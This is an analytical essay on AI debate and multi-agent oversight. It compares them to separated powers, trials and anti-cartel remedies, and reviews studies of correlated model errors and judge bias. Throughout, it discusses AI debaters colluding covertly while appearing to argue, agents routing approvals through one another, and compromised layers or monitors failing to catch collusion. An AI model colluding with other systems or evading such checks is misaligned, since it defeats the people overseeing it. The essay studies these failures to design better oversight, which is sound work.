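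*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews research suggesting that models can coordinate covertly while appearing to talk normally. A debate that looks ordinary therefore doesn't prove that the debaters are opponents.

### Judges with a favourite

Graham and Svolik found that voters often forgive undemocratic conduct by their own side. Debate judges may have a related weakness. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind.

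AI judges tend to favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose answers on a multiple-choice version of the test were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

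Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. This underrating is more worrying for scalable oversight, where the judge is weaker than the systems it supervises. Debate is supposed to correct it by giving the judge reasons as well as answers.

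Voters have another reason for leniency that a debate judge usually lacks. A voter who punishes a candidate from his preferred party may have to accept policies he dislikes, whereas a judge deciding whether some code works loses nothing by ruling against Alice. Developers can also choose their judges, which nobody can do with an electorate. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several people, or giving more weight to those who do well on tests of judgement.

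If both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's preference for similar models can't favour either side. But the debaters and the judge may all accept the same false premise, and then neither debater will challenge it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

In Madison's sense, a branch is independent if the other branches have little control over its appointments and pay. AI debaters are independent of each other in this sense, since Bob can't retrain Alice or cut her reward except by winning, although both depend on the same developer. They can still make the same errors, and several studies have measured how strongly AI models' errors are correlated.

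Goel and colleagues measured similarity with a score called CAPA. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the score removes that effect:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. A CAPA score of 0 means that the pair agrees no more than that, and a positive score means that their mistakes overlap more. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

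Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. In one case, models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed.

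*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were correlated. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models may have learned some outcomes in training, but leaving out 154 questions suspected of this barely changed the result. All three tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

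*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) scored nine models as right or wrong on each of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each question was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

| Study | Models | Measure | Result | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 130 | CAPA | Positive, and higher for more accurate models | 0 |
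| Kim and colleagues, HuggingFace questions | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm questions | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Spiro | 3 | Correlation of forecast errors | 0.77 | Above 0 |
| Kohli | 9 | Correlation of right-or-wrong scores | 0.39 | About 0.06, allowing for hard questions |

### Why most of these numbers don't fit the formula

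The earlier formula for the chance that two checkers both miss an abuse uses *r*, the correlation between two right-or-wrong scores. The percentages from Kim and colleagues can't be used as *r* because they don't measure how often both models are wrong. Two models could choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, whether they fail independently or always fail together.

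CAPA combines several things that the formula keeps separate, including which wrong answer a model prefers and how confident it is. It equals *r* only when there are two possible answers, error rates are equal and probabilities aren't used. The 0.84 figure from Goel and colleagues is even less suitable, because it measures how a judge's marks relate to similarity, not shared errors.

Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is hard to interpret for a different reason, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each pick 40% or 60% at random for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are unrelated, but both are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost as a single forecaster, but the correlation alone can't show that. The models' shared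 tendency to predict "yes" is better evidence of a common fault.

Kohli's measure does fit. The nine models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At those rates, the formula implies that one model would catch about 41% of another's errors, compared with 68% if their errors were unrelated. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates that the panel provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

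Two other papers come closer to the question of copies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares two judges that differed only in the random starting point of their training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. If each checker missed 20% of flaws, one would catch about 61% of the other's misses at a correlation of 0.24, and about 50% at 0.38. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Choosing debaters from different families therefore seems worthwhile, but it removes only part of the overlap in their errors.

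None of these studies measured what happens when a model is rewarded for finding another's mistakes. A model may make an error when it answers a question but recognise the same error when it has a reason to look, and debate depends on this. But rivalry doesn't guarantee that models will look for errors independently. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes debaters that repeated each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the facts separately.

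Human judges may not be fully independent of the models either. Spiro compared errors by topic and found that, before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters overestimated roughly the same kinds of events as the models later did. The comparison covers only five topics, so the match could be chance. But a model that learned from human writing might well share its judges' blind spots.

### Closer to a trial than a constitution

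Branches of government defend their authority, so a Congress that blocks a sound programme to win a concession has used its power successfully. An AI debate, by contrast, fails if a debater successfully argues against a correct answer. Many disputes between branches also have no correct answer, because they are about whose preferences should prevail.

A trial is a better comparison. Someone who may know little about the subject answers a specific question, relying on two opponents for evidence, like the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Irving and colleagues recommend studying when legal arguments reach the truth. An important difference is that lawyers have to argue for their clients, while debaters in Irving and colleagues' game can choose their answers, and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. For experiments with human debaters, the paper suggests assigning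 sides at random, because otherwise both people might be honest.

Irving and colleagues also want the judge to reward a debater who shows that a question is too hard to settle. The person who asked then knows not to rely on either answer. A deadlock in government, by contrast, leaves the existing law in force, which may suit one side very well.

Jiang and colleagues modelled their cooperative alternative on mediation, where a third party helps two sides reach agreement instead of ruling between them. Such cooperation between dishonest systems would look much like collusion.

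Separated powers also differ from AI debate in that the branches deal with each other for years, and their members remember past disputes and favors. This can lead to retaliation, as in the US Senate's fights over the rules for confirming nominees, or to restraint, as when British governments let an opposition MP chair the Public Accounts Committee.

That kind of give and take would be dangerous between debaters. According to Idowu and colleagues, collusion is easiest when outside monitoring is weak and a small group meets repeatedly, whose members can see what the others do and punish defectors. Developers therefore have good reason to erase debaters' memories between debates, which is impossible with legislators. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, regularly resetting the offline data centre helps limit how many coordinated actions the system can take. AI agents that work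 together for weeks and keep shared records would be much more like a government.

### AI systems with branches

Some designers have copied separated powers more literally by dividing control over a single action among several components. Unlike a debater, a component can stop the action by withholding approval.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) takes its model from imperial China, where one department drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. It applies the same division to AI agents that can run commands and change files. In one experiment, three models from different families were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Of the 2,250 attempts, 86 produced no usable decision, so such a system needs a rule for when the reviewer gives no clear answer. The paper also cites a warning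 that the separation fails if agents can route approvals through one another. A Senate has much the same weakness if its majority confirms anyone nominated by a president of its own party.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a design for large companies in which an AI layer suggests an action, a second layer decides by applying fixed rules, and a third issues the permission. Fixed rules have no party loyalty, but they catch only what the people who wrote them anticipated. Goujon argues that no layer except the deciding one could expand the system's powers alone, if the deciding layer receives sound information. This argument does not cover two compromised layers acting together. He reports no experiments.

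*AgentCity* (2026) gives each branch to a different kind of decision-maker. AI agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people settle disputes. People also set the basic terms, such as how the system scores an agent's reputation, so agents can't rewrite the standards that apply to them. This division could reduce correlated error, because a mistake common to language models won't necessarily affect the software or the people. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a similar three-way division for markets run by AI agents, where a digital contract limits what each agent may do.

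*Agoran* (2025) applies the idea to a marketplace for mobile network capacity. Its "judicial" agent screens negotiations for signs of collusion, using rules that the "legislative" agent maintains. Because both agents depend on the same rules, the judicial agent may also miss any form of collusion that the rules don't cover.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Governments have long tried to stop companies from secretly agreeing to raise prices. Idowu and colleagues sort the remedies into five groups (penalties, rewards for confessing, monitoring, changes to the market and rules of governance) and suggest an AI version of each. Most are proposals, but experiments by other researchers support a few.

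In a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024), pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers penalised any program whose price rose above the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when it was large. In another experiment, Keppo and colleagues (2025) found less collusion among language models when there were more of them and they used different algorithms.

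The penalty worked in a market where the overseer could see every price. In a debate, the overseer would have to notice that Bob hadn't mentioned a flaw, and people use debate because they can't find such flaws themselves. Variety among models is easier to arrange, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the best models will still share many errors.

The reward for being the first to confess can be very large. When European regulators fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the scheme. A zero-sum debate already rewards Bob for exposing Alice, so it would be more useful to add a third system that is rewarded for showing that both had hidden something. Its claims would need careful checking, because it would also have a reason to make false accusations. The threat of later punishment may also do little to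 deter an AI system, since developers can reset or copy it without carrying over its record.

A monitor would also struggle to tell whether two debaters were colluding. Idowu and colleagues note that systems with similar training may behave alike without coordinating, so debaters that both fail to mention a flaw may only share a blind spot.

Idowu and colleagues also recommend keeping oversight separate from operation. The team that trains AI agents for performance shouldn't decide what counts as evidence of collusion, and outside auditors should review the system periodically. This would put some check on the company itself, which debate does not do. But an auditor whom the company can dismiss at will would be as vulnerable as the inspectors general whom Trump fired in 2025.
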